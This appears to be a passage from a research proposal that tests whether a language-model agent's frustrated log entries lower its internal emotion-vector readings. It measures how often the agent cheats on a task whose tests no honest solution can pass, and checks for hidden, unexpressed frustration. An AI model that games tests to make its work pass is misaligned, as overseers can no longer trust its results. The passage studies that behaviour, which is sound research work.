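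A standard transformer can't literally drain a stored emotion by expressing it, because it doesn't change what it stored about earlier tokens. If a model writes an angry sentence after a failure, the sentence only adds information that can affect later tokens, and the record of the failure stays the same. Writing the sentence could still have the same effect as draining the emotion if it made the model respond less strongly to the failure from then on.

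There is good reason to expect the opposite, because a language model learns to continue text, and an angry paragraph is usually followed by more anger. The experiment would be useful because this prediction differs from that of Freud's account. It would need a model with public weights, such as Qwen3-8B, and emotion vectors already tested on that model.

The agent would first fail the same programming test several times. The experimenter would then insert a log entry, followed by a short neutral passage and a new task whose tests no honest solution can pass. The entries would be equally long and differ only in what they express. The table shows the "frustrated" reading expected when the agent later returns to the subject of its failures, compared with the reading after an entry that only states the facts.

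| Log entry | If expression discharges affect | If the model continues the tone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own frustration | Lower | Higher |
| Another agent's frustration, in quotation marks | The same | Higher |
| A calm denial of any frustration | The same | The same or lower |

The experimenter has to supply the entries, because an agent that could choose whether to complain might do so mainly in runs where its frustration reading was already highest. Complaining would then appear to raise the reading. Adding runs in which the agent repairs the program would show whether fixing the problem lowers the reading more than words do.

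The calm denial needs a second measurement. Claude has separate vectors for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't express, so the experimenter should look for similar vectors in the model under test. If activation of the "frustrated" vector fell while activation of the vector for unexpressed frustration rose, the model would be representing a person who hides frustration, which is different from having less of it.

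The agent's behavior on the new task would show whether any of this affects its choices. With about 160 runs per condition, the experimenter could reliably distinguish a 30% cheating rate from a 45% rate. If complaining lowered both the reading and the cheating rate, the experimenter could use steering to restore the reading to its earlier level. If cheating rose again, the lower reading would probably explain the improvement. If it didn't, the complaint may have helped in some other way, perhaps by stating clearly what was wrong with the tests.
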